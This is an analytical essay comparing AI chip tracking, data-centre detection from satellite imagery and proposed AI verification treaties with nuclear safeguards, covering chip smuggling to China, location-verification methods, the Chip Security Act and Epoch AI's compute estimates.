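Resale causes a different problem, because the chip's identity is genuine but the record of its owner is out of date. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) explains in an interview in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) that a chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. Each sale is an opportunity for smuggling, and most of these chips are made outside the United States, where American police cannot easily act. Smuggling can be as crude as labelling shipments as tea or toys, which Chinese dealers told reporters they had done.

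The Taiwanese company Gigabyte recently traced one such server. Bloomberg had reported that a Gigabyte system with 72 of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips was in a Shanghai data centre, identifying the chips from serial numbers in Chinese documents. According to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026), Gigabyte matched the numbers to a server it had sent to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, but did not know how the server had got to China. Gigabyte made this match only after journalists had found the server.

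A single inspection does not rule out smuggling. One broker's order of 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million, was large enough to trigger a mandatory visit by Nvidia staff to check the installation, but Epoch AI still includes those chips in its list of smuggled goods. Nuclear inspectors leave seals and cameras behind to detect changes after a visit.

CNAS recommends that companies notify the US government whenever they export, re-export or transfer ownership of a controlled chip. These notifications would resemble the monthly reports of stock changes that states send to the IAEA, and would probably do more about resale than any other single step. But a smuggler can fail to file a notification, and someone would still have to check the reports against the chips.

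Chips sold before tracking began may be the hardest to account for. A new ledger would have to start with a declaration of existing stock, and holders of smuggled chips would have a strong reason to leave them out. As with Iran's rotors, later inspections could not recover the missing information.

Owners could also report working chips as broken and scrapped, much as Iran wrote off uranium as lost. Inspectors would have to see the scrap to prevent this.

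### What 1 per cent would mean

If 660,000 H100-equivalents are 3 per cent of the world's stock, the stock was about 22 million at the end of 2025. A world ledger that was 99 per cent complete would leave 220,000 of them unaccounted for. In theory, a cluster of that size could finish the 10²⁶-operation training run in about 13 days.

A cluster of 220,000 H100-equivalents would be large, though not the largest. Tavenner compares the roughly 450,000 chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025 to one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. By that comparison, the cluster would be between a third and two-thirds the size of one of those supercomputers.

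The 1 per cent error in the example is also optimistic. Epoch AI's estimated range for chips smuggled to China alone is equivalent to 1.3 to 7.3 per cent of the world's stock.

A 1 per cent gap in the plutonium accounts at Rokkasho may be only measurement error, but a gap in a chip ledger consists of particular missing chips, each with a serial number and a last recorded owner. Investigators can look for them one by one, starting with the owners missing the most chips. Chip accounting has this advantage only for chips that were entered in the ledger.

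### Checking where a chip is

CSET's researchers reviewed five ways to check a chip's location: physical inspections, inspections by mail, inspections by video, inventory software, and electronic methods of locating the chip. They asked whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and one electronic method, ping-based verification, met all four criteria.

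In a ping-based check, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply, which the chip signs with its secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a reply within 5 milliseconds, the round trip is at most 1,000 km, so the chip is within 500 km and cannot be in mainland China. A smuggler can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but not closer, because the signal cannot be sped up. The method fails if someone extracts the key and installs it in another machine near the server.

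Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports, citing CSET, that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to identify a building. A chip that stops replying may be in China, but it may also be switched off, broken or disconnected. The checks therefore produce only leads, so somebody has to visit the chip's last known address.

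CSET also simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare costs. In every scenario, pings detected at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections. Feldgoise still sees inspections as a useful supplement and warns that the ping method has serious limitations.

US authorities have also hidden tracking devices in chip shipments they considered likely to be diverted, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). The devices can expose a smuggling route, but they don't help check chips that have already arrived.

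Nvidia announced a broader measure on 30 November 2026. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the company will require "neoclouds" outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence software. Neoclouds are newer companies that rent out AI computing power. The software uses server data and signal delays to check whether chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia has not given a start date.

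Fleet Intelligence already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, but even 100,000 B200s would amount to only about 1 per cent of the 22 million H100-equivalents that existed a year ago. The requirement should increase that share, but it does not apply to every owner, and Nvidia would be checking its own customers. Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that "no company alone can stop smuggling" (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he also acknowledged at the hearing that smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips into China.

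Some critics think location is the wrong thing to check. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a GPU in Singapore might be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. The point is sound, and Epoch AI's figures leave out Chinese customers who rent chips abroad. But it is a reason to record the user as well as the location, since a regulator who doesn't know where a chip is will struggle to find out who is using it. The article also claims that tracking is not feasible at scale, but that claim looks weaker now that Nvidia is doing some of it.

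### The Chip Security Act

No US law yet requires location checks on exported AI chips in general. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require them. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia staff told him privately that the company could track its chips. Foster has nothing in writing, but Nvidia's announcement in November supports his account.

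Electronic tracking is optional under the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), which lists periodic audits at the buyer's site, periodic certification by an American company that controls the chips, and ping-based checks, and lets the government approve other methods. Certification is the weakest of these because it depends on the company's account of its own stock, though the draft requires the government to find that the company's control is continuous and secure.

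A House committee passed a version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026 that gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement, and then only "to the maximum extent practicable". Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits but not random or short-notice ones, so a company could move incriminating equipment before the auditors came. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the history of safeguards supports the objection. Iraq planned around inspectors' regular visits to Tuwaitha, and an unannounced visit exposed the altered cascades at Fordow.

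Huizenga's (2026) June amendment to the annual defence bill would start with a government assessment of which security mechanisms are reliable. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that on 3 December Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval congressional leaders needed to add the Chip Security Act to the defence bill. Congress had not released the final text by 4 December. Faisal describes the requirement as "location tracking or inventory monitoring", so some exporters may be able to comply without any electronic check.

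Under the March text, the requirement would apply to chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. It would apparently not cover chips that are already abroad and stay with their owners, chips in the United States, or chips that Chinese companies make for themselves. The law would give American officials a partial record of one country's exports, and that record would start years after the smuggling began.

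## Finding AI data centres from outside

A handful of unrecorded chips can run in an office, but tens of thousands need a data centre with a large electricity supply and a lot of cooling equipment. Iran could enrich uranium in a plain hall that drew about as much power as a supermarket. If large data centres are much easier to spot than a hall like that, outsiders might find the ones a government hasn't declared, even without a complete record of the chips.

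The most detailed public evidence on finding AI data centres from outside comes from Epoch AI, the research group behind the smuggling estimates. Its analysts have no right to enter the large data centres they map, so they use news reports, public records and satellite images that anyone can buy.

### From a news story to a chip count

Epoch AI usually first learns of a site from a company announcement, a press report, a social media post or another group's database, according to its *Methodology*. For example, The New York Times alerted it to Amazon's data centres in Mississippi. The analysts knew only the county, so they searched satellite images for freshly cleared land and recognized the buildings there by their resemblance to an Amazon site in Indiana.

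From above, an AI data centre looks much like a warehouse apart from the equipment around it. Analysts look for cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. They also read permits. American companies generally need an air quality permit for diesel generators, and the permit lists how many there are and how much power each can supply.

The next step is to estimate the site's IT power, which is the power its computers can use. Nearly all of that power turns into heat, so the owner has to install enough cooling to match, and analysts can work backwards from the cooling equipment:

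**IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead**

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting. Epoch AI estimated the capacity of each unit by comparing the specifications of hundreds of cooling products with features visible from above, such as the number and width of the fans. At one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, it counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated a total capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). The water flow through the towers, as listed in a permit, implies almost exactly the same capacity.

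Most estimates will be less accurate. Owners can run similar-looking cooling units at different intensities, so the specifications imply that the true cooling capacity could be between half and twice the estimate. Epoch AI's errors have been smaller in practice. Where it could check its power estimates against other evidence, they were 77 to 118 per cent of the reference figure, but it had adjusted the model using some of the same reference data, so this was not a fully independent test. Analysts also have to identify the type of cooling correctly. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1,500 MW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

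Finally, the analysts divide the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of server and network power, to get the number of chips. Satellite images don't show the chips, so unless the owner has disclosed the model, Epoch AI infers it from what the company was buying a few months earlier. A wrong guess can change the count more than an error in the cooling estimate. By Epoch AI's figures, Huawei's chips at one Chinese site use about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, while the chips at Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, use about 0.85. A 100 MW site could therefore hold 48,000 H100-equivalents or 118,000, depending on the chips.

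### How much of the world's computing the survey covers

On 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its survey covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent range of 30 to 79 per cent. It gets this share by comparing capacity at the sites it has studied with the total capacity of AI chips that manufacturers have sold.

Press reports disagree about what an earlier figure of 15 per cent measured. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quoted Epoch AI as saying that it was the share its map covered in November 2025. TechSpot, drawing on the same interview, wrote that it was the share in data centres too obscure for the group to find, which would mean the map had missed very little.

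404 Media was right that Epoch AI's survey covered about 15 per cent of the AI computing power delivered worldwide. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) reports that the survey then included 13 American sites, with about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered. The true share may have been slightly lower, because Epoch AI's later study of smuggling implies a world stock of about 22 million at the end of 2025. Coverage had reached 44 per cent across 86 sites by September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

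Most of the chips in the other 54 per cent are probably in ordinary commercial buildings that nobody has studied yet, rather than in hidden facilities. Epoch AI mostly leaves out data centres that opened before 2024, and it looks for the largest sites first. It also says that many sites under 100 MW could together hold a significant share of the world's computing capacity.

Coverage of China is especially thin. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a chart based on Epoch AI's data, notes that only three of the 86 sites were Chinese and attributes this to the limits of open sources. A patient searcher may be able to find more. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, say their firm, SemiAnalysis, tracks more than 1,000 data centres in China, although its count is not limited to large AI sites. They also report that published estimates of the country's total capacity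 differ by a factor of 15, so finding the buildings has not yet produced agreement on their capacity.

### Huawei's campus at Horinger

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) gives the most detailed public estimate for a Chinese site, Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI bought high-resolution images of the campus's three zones. All three contain nearly identical three-storey buildings, but the northern buildings have few cooling towers. AI servers produce far more heat than ordinary ones, so the analysts concluded that the northern buildings probably held no powerful AI chips.

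That left four buildings with enough cooling for 286 MW of IT power. To find out whether they were running, the analysts looked for water vapour above the cooling towers and for the coloured smears that moving fan blades leave in images. By August 2026 three of the four showed signs of operation.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates the IT power in use at 170 MW. The analysts left out the fourth building and assumed that only about 76 per cent of the racks were occupied, a rate reported for the surrounding district. They then used estimates of Huawei's chip sales to infer which models the company had available when each building opened. This gave an estimate of about 113,000 chips, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, or about 7 per cent of Colossus 2's capacity.

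The 90 per cent range is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. That is precise enough to show that Horinger is far smaller than Colossus 2. But if a treaty limited each site to 100,000 H100-equivalents, an estimate like this could not show whether Huawei was complying.

Satellite images also show little about who uses a site. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* covers a larger Chinese data centre, with an estimated 123,000 H100-equivalents, and describes the chips there as only "possibly" owned and used by ByteDance, the company behind TikTok.

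Horinger shows that the method can work in a less open country, but Huawei was not keeping the campus secret. Construction began in October 2023 after an official ceremony, Huawei's own documents describe the servers, and the local government announced when it had accepted the fourth building as complete.

### Owners who are not hiding

Nearly every site in the survey has an owner who was willing to have it found. Companies announce data centres to impress investors, apply for permits because the law requires it, and sometimes post the number of chips online. A state breaking an agreement would do none of this. The 46 per cent figure is therefore not the probability that Epoch AI would find a secret data centre. Nobody can calculate that probability from the survey without knowing how many secret sites existed.

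The search in Mississippi resembles the one for Natanz, which researchers found in commercial images only after an exile group said roughly where to look. In Epoch AI's account, the closest case to an unprompted discovery was in New Albany, Ohio, where analysts looking for part of a Meta data centre came across Amazon and Microsoft sites. But they were searching a business park where they already expected to find a data centre.

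Satellite images are much better for checking a known site than for finding a new one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* gives the example of a data centre at Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. In April 2025 the company building it announced that the steel structures were complete, but images showed that it had not finished laying the foundations. In Memphis, photographs taken from an aeroplane showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's first Colossus data centre, which had permission for 15. xAI removed the extra turbines after public complaints.

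The same study concludes that images are poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch, because even very large ones can look too much like other industrial buildings. The study, written by a trained image analyst, describes automated searching as still mostly an idea.

Governments can find more than a research group that buys commercial images, because they have their own satellites, intercepted communications and informants. Heat-sensing images may also help, and a commercial satellite launched in March 2026 can take them at 3.5-metre resolution. An intelligence agency could therefore probably find more than the survey indicates when owners are not hiding their sites, but Epoch AI would probably find less if owners were hiding them.

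### A data centre beside a centrifuge plant

The table compares two clusters with a centrifuge plant the size of Fordow to show how much easier a data centre is to see than the plants that escaped nuclear inspectors. For the clusters, it uses about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, which is the ratio at both Horinger (170 MW for 113,000 chips) and the first Colossus (a published capacity of 300 MW for 200,000 chips).

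| | Fordow-sized centrifuge plant | 10,000 AI chips | 100,000 AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 0.02–0.17 MW | 15 MW | 150 MW |
| Floor area | 3,900 m² | 15,000 m² | 150,000 m² |
| Cooling towers of the Omaha type | Under a hundredth of one | Half of one | Five |
| Time to build | About 3 years | 18–30 months | 18–30 months |

The floor areas for the chips assume the power per square metre planned at Ajman, which was 100 MW on 100,000 square metres. The construction time for the centrifuge plant is how long the pilot plant at Natanz took from the reported start of work to the first uranium gas. For data centres, the table uses the Federation of American Scientists' figure for most projects, from concept to opening.

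A cluster of 100,000 AI chips uses roughly 900 times as much power as an enrichment plant like Fordow, even assuming inefficient centrifuges. The cluster must also release that power as heat around the clock, and Epoch AI says it is "hard to hide the massive chillers" this requires. Searchers can also look for the electricity supply. At Tarmiya, in Iraq, an oversized supply gave inspectors a clue when they visited after the 1991 Gulf War.

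Construction time is less helpful to the searcher, because large building works are visible from space but don't last long. Epoch AI found that the biggest sites took between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a total power capacity of 1,000 MW. American analysts needed about six years to get from the first signs of North Korean work in Syria to the photographs that identified the reactor. A search that slow could easily end after the data centre had opened and finished training a model.

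### Where the searcher's advantage runs out

A cluster of 10,000 chips still uses about 90 times as much power as the centrifuge plant, but this comparison makes the cluster seem easier to find than it is. A searcher has to distinguish a 15 MW data centre from factories, cold stores and ordinary data centres, and a great many of these use several megawatts.

The Federation of American Scientists limits its analysis mainly to sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, because smaller ones may occupy existing buildings and lack the usual visible features. Epoch AI says its survey is more likely to miss sites below 100 MW. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, the searcher's advantage therefore starts to fade at about 67,000 chips (100 MW) and has mostly gone by about 33,000 (50 MW). These boundaries are rough because they come from analysts' experience with sites that nobody was hiding.

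A lot of training is possible below them. At the H100 speeds used earlier, 33,000 chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about three months. A 50 MW site with chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2 would hold about 59,000 H100-equivalents and could finish the same run in seven weeks. As chips become more efficient, an owner can fit more computing into a site of the same size, so a fixed limit on training becomes harder to check from above every year.

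Violations would be much easier to find if a limit applied only to the very largest projects. Colossus 2 holds about 1.1 million H100-equivalents and uses 946 MW of IT power, according to Epoch AI. A secret data centre of that size would need about 30 cooling towers like those in Omaha. In late 2025 Epoch AI projected that, if trends held, the largest training run two years later could use 2.5 million H100-equivalents. At the efficiency of Colossus 2, that would take more than 2,000 MW.

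### Why imagery is only a supplement

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) reviewed ways to check that no state has an undeclared AI cluster. They class satellite and aerial images, open-source information, suppliers' records and inspections of suspect sites as supplementary. They consider these methods either too narrow to do the job or clearly possible to evade even when inspectors carry them out well.

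Suppliers' records can help locate data centres because these need many specialized components besides chips, and the companies that sell the components may know where they went. But much of what a data centre buys, including generators and transformers, also has ordinary uses, and governments kept such dual-use goods out of the Additional Protocol.

A more basic limitation of inspections is that inspectors need to know where to go. Baker and colleagues expect sites to be located through images and open-source information, so inspections cannot uncover a site that was missed in both.

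The paper ranks national intelligence more highly, as one of six approaches that could each, in principle, verify an agreement alone. Intelligence agencies can work without the other state's cooperation, as they did at Natanz, Fordow and Dair Alzour. But Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear and note that third parties find intelligence hard to check, as the IAEA did in Syria.

They also give a main role to whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and tracking samples of chips from manufacture to destruction. Their ranking is based on published research and 18 expert interviews, and no inspectorate has yet tried the methods on a state that was trying to hide something.

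The supplementary methods can still make the others more effective. For example, a government hiding a data centre from satellites has to spend more and involve more people, any of whom might reveal it.

### Training across many sites

The estimates of size so far assume that the chips are in one place. Developers have good reason to put them there, because chips training a model together exchange data constantly and the links within a building are fast. Some training methods need less exchange between groups of chips, so developers can spread the work over distant sites.

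Baker and colleagues (2025) considered "the growing success of decentralized AI development" a challenge to both inspections and satellite searches. This success does not show that a state could train a leading model entirely at sites too small to notice, because that depends on how much training slows as the number of sites grows and the links between them get slower. Running a finished model is easier to disperse than training one, since each copy can answer its own users without waiting for the others.

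If dispersed training works well enough, searchers can no longer judge how visible a cluster is from its total size. A chip ledger that was 99 per cent complete would have missed about 220,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If the missing chips were as efficient as those at Colossus 2, they would need about 190 MW at a single site, more than Horinger uses now. Spread evenly over ten sites, they would need 19 MW at each, well below the size at which searchers have much of an advantage.

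Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programmes and checks on the chips themselves could still work if a cluster is split into small sites. Splitting it does not reduce the number of chips that have to go missing from the records, and it probably increases the number of people who know about them.

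## Which parts of the comparison hold for AI chips and which fail

Chip records matter most where searches from outside are least effective, such as when a cluster is split among small sites. How much nuclear experience can help with those records depends on what a chip corresponds to in nuclear safeguards.

### A chip is closer to a centrifuge than to uranium

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the usual comparison, in which making chips is like mining uranium and training a model is like enriching it. A footnote points out that this comparison is flawed, because enrichment changes the uranium but training leaves the chip as it was. Training processes data, and the chip is the machine that processes it. A chip therefore corresponds to a centrifuge, a data centre to an enrichment plant, and a trained model to the enriched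 uranium.

Chip accounting is like the count of centrifuge parts that Iran accepted in 2015. But inspectors in Iran also counted uranium, and they could still do so after they lost access to the centrifuge workshops. AI has no equivalent material to count, because anyone can copy a data set and training doesn't use it up. Inspectors who lose track of the chips therefore have no other stock to check.

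### Undeclared work and undeclared clusters

Baker and colleagues based their framework for verifying AI agreements on the IAEA's two questions, whether a declaration is correct and whether it is complete. For AI, a correct declaration accurately describes how a company trained or ran its models. They added a third question, whether the declared work was allowed, which is easier for nuclear inspectors to answer. An inspector who measures uranium at 4 per cent enrichment knows at once whether it is under an agreed limit. An accurate account of a training run doesn't show whether the resulting model is dangerous, so somebody has to test the model.

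A government's declaration of its AI chips can be incomplete in two ways. It can leave out work done on a cluster that inspectors know about, or it can leave out a whole cluster. Iraq did the nuclear equivalent of both, irradiating undeclared uranium in an inspected reactor while it secretly built an enrichment plant at Tarmiya.

To catch undeclared work on a known cluster, Baker and colleagues propose accounting for what the chips do. Sensors would record the chips' power use, analysts would estimate from it how many operations the chips had performed, and they would then subtract the work the owner had declared:

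**Unexplained computing = operations performed − operations declared**

This is a material balance, and it has the same measurement problem as Rokkasho because inspectors can only estimate the number of operations. At the speeds used earlier, 100,000 H100s running for 90 days would perform about 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations. An uncertainty of 1 per cent would be 3.1 × 10²⁴ operations. One draft treaty would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations, so the owner could fit three banned runs within the error.

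The 1 per cent is only an illustration, because nobody has yet built such a system and measured its accuracy. Baker and colleagues accept that outside sensors suit agreements that can tolerate a small share of undeclared work. An agreement that limited only the very largest training runs could tolerate that share, but one with a low ceiling on training runs could not.

### The weakest check

Baker and colleagues conclude that a verification system is only about as strong as its weakest part, because a government that wants to cheat will choose the route where it is least likely to be caught.

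Suppose inspectors have a 0.9 chance of catching a government that diverts chips from declared sites for forbidden work, and a 0.2 chance of finding a hidden site. A government that can do either will build the hidden site and go undetected four times out of five. Improving detection at declared sites to 0.99 would not deter it, but raising the chance of finding a hidden site to 0.4 would double its risk. Nuclear safeguards before 1991 had this imbalance, since inspectors carefully counted declared material at Tuwaitha but did almost nothing to search for undeclared activity.

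The rule is approximate, as Baker and colleagues say. A government might prefer the riskier route because a hidden site costs too much, or it might cheat a little in several places and combine the results.

The example also treats the two routes as separate, when they are often connected. A hidden data centre needs chips, and if they come from the declared stock, the government has to hide both the missing chips and the site. It has a 0.1 chance of hiding the chips and a 0.8 chance of hiding the site. If those chances are independent, it succeeds with probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so inspectors catch it 92 per cent of the time. Raising the inspectors' chance of noticing missing chips from 0.9 to 0.99 now helps a good deal, because it cuts the government's chance of success from 8 per cent to 0.8 per cent.

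In practice the chances won't be fully independent, since a government good at forging records is probably good at hiding buildings too. A supply of chips that were never in the ledger is a larger problem, because the government then only has to hide the site, and the chance of catching it drops back to 0.2. A good ledger can therefore make up for poor detection of sites only if a government has no unrecorded chips and no secret factory to make them.

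Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) similarly argue in *How to Catch a GPU* that if an agreement tracked every new chip from the factory onward, inspectors would need to search for hidden capacity only at the start, because no new chips could reach a hidden site afterwards. This assumes that no chips escape tracking, but smuggling is unlikely to stop completely. Still, even imperfect tracking would turn an open-ended search into one mainly for chips made before tracking began.

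### What AI proposals borrow from the IAEA

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) reviewed 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states and looked for an AI equivalent of each. Krawec assessed how hard each tool would be to build, whether it needs international cooperation, who would want it and how soon it could work, but did not address whether the world needs an "IAEA for AI".

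Of the three tools Krawec discusses in detail, the most feasible is a database of public information, modelled on one that the IAEA updates twice a day with news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts. Software tags each item and IAEA analysts check the tags. An independent research group could build an AI version without anyone's permission, and Epoch AI's survey of data centres already does part of this work.

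Some states voluntarily send the IAEA trade data, and AI companies could likewise publish more about their computing and safety tests. Krawec rates such voluntary reporting by AI companies as moderately feasible because it depends on their goodwill.

The itemized inventory, a list of all the hardware in each data centre, is the least feasible of the three. AI verification would therefore probably develop in the reverse order from nuclear safeguards, where inventories came first and the IAEA added open sources later. The obstacle to an inventory is political, because data centre operators could easily list their chips but no international body can make them do so. A determined government can most easily evade the tools that need no consent, so a high feasibility rating doesn't mean that a tool would catch much.

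Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for limiting or verifying AI development. The table lists some of the main measures, with the number of proposals that include each one and the nearest nuclear practice.

| Measure | Nearest nuclear practice | Proposals, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors on site | Routine inspections | 7 |
| Registry of chip locations | Inventory reports | 7 |
| Tracking chip production | Counting centrifuge parts in Iran | 6 |
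| Challenge inspections of suspect sites | Special inspections | 6 |
| Satellite images | Satellite images | 6 |
| Tamper-proof cameras | Cameras and seals | 5 |
| Protection for whistleblowers | No formal equivalent | 5 |

Two of the eight proposals include no measure for finding hidden facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten find that the proposals as a group concentrate on supervising known chips. That repeats the old emphasis of nuclear safeguards on declared sites. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) cites Iraq as a warning and argues that inspections of exported chips should always form part of a wider system. It also finds some nuclear safeguards hardware useful for chips, such as a system that combines cameras with laser scanners to detect movement across an invisible boundary around guarded items.

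The most detailed draft treaty among the eight comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that believes superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors, who would be on site. Owners would have to keep any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents in a monitored facility.

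The limit of 16 chips works much as limits on centrifuges did in Iran, by making a violation slow. At the speeds used earlier, 16 H100s would need about five years to complete a run of 10²⁴ operations, where the ban begins. The limit protects the approval rule much less well, because the same chips could finish a run of 10²² operations in 18 days. An owner could therefore easily do unreported training in the range that inspectors are supposed to approve.

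This draft models its challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention rather than the IAEA. A member state could request an inspection of a suspect site, subject to approval by the treaty's council. The council would start with two members, the United States and China, and would make such decisions by consensus. Either country could therefore block a challenge inspection of its own territory, which would leave the treaty's inspectors in a worse position than the IAEA was in when its Board backed the request to North Korea.

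### Chips leave no dust

Swipe samples showed what had happened at Yongbyon and Kalaye even after the work had stopped. But a chip that has trained a forbidden model looks the same as any other, and an empty data centre holds no particles that would show what its chips did. Chips also aren't radioactive, which would make them harder for border officials to detect than nuclear material, as Sastry and colleagues note.

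Evidence of past work has to come from records kept at the time. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for operations and memory use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) considers them weak evidence against a hostile owner because Nvidia designed them for debugging and firmware can access them. It cites an estimate that better counters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough, so inspectors under a treaty signed today might have to wait five and a half to eight years for them.

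Security is the other difficulty. Baker and colleagues report that in 2024 researchers found 55 weaknesses in the systems Intel and AMD use to protect computations and verify hardware. Manufacturers usually can't fix a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, by the paper's figures.

Ansari argues that the hardware doesn't have to be unbreakable, as long as tampering leaves evidence. IAEA seals work on this principle, and it is a sensible standard. But a seal is useful only if an inspector comes back to look at it, so tamper-evident chips would still require regular access to data centres.

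Devices outside the chip avoid some of these problems. Besides power sensors, Baker and colleagues propose network taps, which record samples of the data passing between chips. Technicians could fit some versions to existing equipment. But the taps would record nothing from before their installation, and if an owner disconnected them for a month, inspectors would have no equivalent of the dust at nuclear sites from which to reconstruct that month's activity.

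### A limit that has to keep falling

The IAEA can use a fixed significant quantity because the physics of a bomb doesn't change. No such number exists for AI. Four of the eight proposals set a strict ceiling on training, and these ceilings range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a factor of a thousand.

Even a well-chosen ceiling would go out of date. Scher and colleagues cite research finding that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall each year to about a third of the previous year's number, as developers find better methods. Suppose a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today is just dangerous enough to ban. After four years at that rate, a developer could match it with 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations. Work that now takes 30,000 H100s about three months could then be done in the same time by 370 of them, drawing roughly half a megawatt. With the chips current by then, the developer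 would need even fewer.

A cluster of that size is far too small to find from the air. Koopmanschap and Barten think open searches can still find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is hiding them, so they are more optimistic than the satellite-image analysts quoted earlier. They base their figure of 10,000 on one image classifier, which found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. As the ceiling falls, they expect searches for hidden sites to fail before factory controls and supervision of known chips do.

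Progress is also uneven. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. A limit on training also does not cover some improvements. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that a finished model can gain new abilities by doing more computing when it answers a question, without another training run.

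Scher and colleagues respond by proposing to restrict research into better training methods. This would keep the ceiling useful for longer but make inspection much harder. Inspectors would have to monitor what thousands or tens of thousands of researchers were working on, and researchers can work on ideas without a data centre. The IAEA already has this difficulty with computer studies of nuclear weapons.

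Baker and colleagues have a more modest aim. They doubt that anyone could hold back a particular AI ability indefinitely, and would use verification to watch the most advanced work and give governments time to prepare defences. A moving limit is less of a problem here, because inspectors would follow the largest projects instead of enforcing a fixed limit. I think this is the more realistic use of chip accounting, though it would not satisfy people who believe that some AI systems must never exist.

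### The finished model can be copied

The IAEA sets its deadlines by how long a state would need to turn stolen material into weapon parts. A trained model needs no comparable step before its owner can use it, so inspectors have to detect a forbidden run while it is still running. Daley warns that a system that detects a run only after somebody has copied the model "provides information, not a warning". At the speeds used earlier, 100,000 H100s could finish 10²⁶ operations in 29 days, so even a monthly inspection might come too late.

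A trained model consists of numbers called weights. A large model's weights may take up terabytes, which fit on a few ordinary hard drives, so inspectors who seized a data centre could not be sure they had the only copy. Iraq, by contrast, could no longer make a bomb from its highly enriched fuel once inspectors had removed it.

Published weights let someone with moderate expertise skip the expensive training, whereas someone with a published bomb design still needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Sastry and colleagues consider this one of the most serious limits of the nuclear comparison. Some models above the ceiling that Scher and colleagues propose are already public. One is DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and which people around the world have downloaded.

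Chip limits would still have some effect after a model leaked. Running one copy takes much less computing than training the model, but running millions of copies takes a great deal. A group that stole a powerful model but had few chips could use it only on a small scale. This would protect against some dangers more than others, since a single copy may be enough to help plan an attack.

### Using chips in another country

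An enrichment plant's product is a physical substance that someone has to carry to wherever a government wants to use it. But an AI developer can rent chips in another country, send them work over the internet and receive the trained model the same way, even if the ledger lists every chip's location and serial number correctly.

Under nuclear safeguards, each state answers for the material and plants it controls. This works less well for AI chips, because a government can rent computing in another state. Baker and colleagues conclude that every state hosting large amounts of computing would need to join an agreement, because any of them could rent it to a government that had promised restraint.

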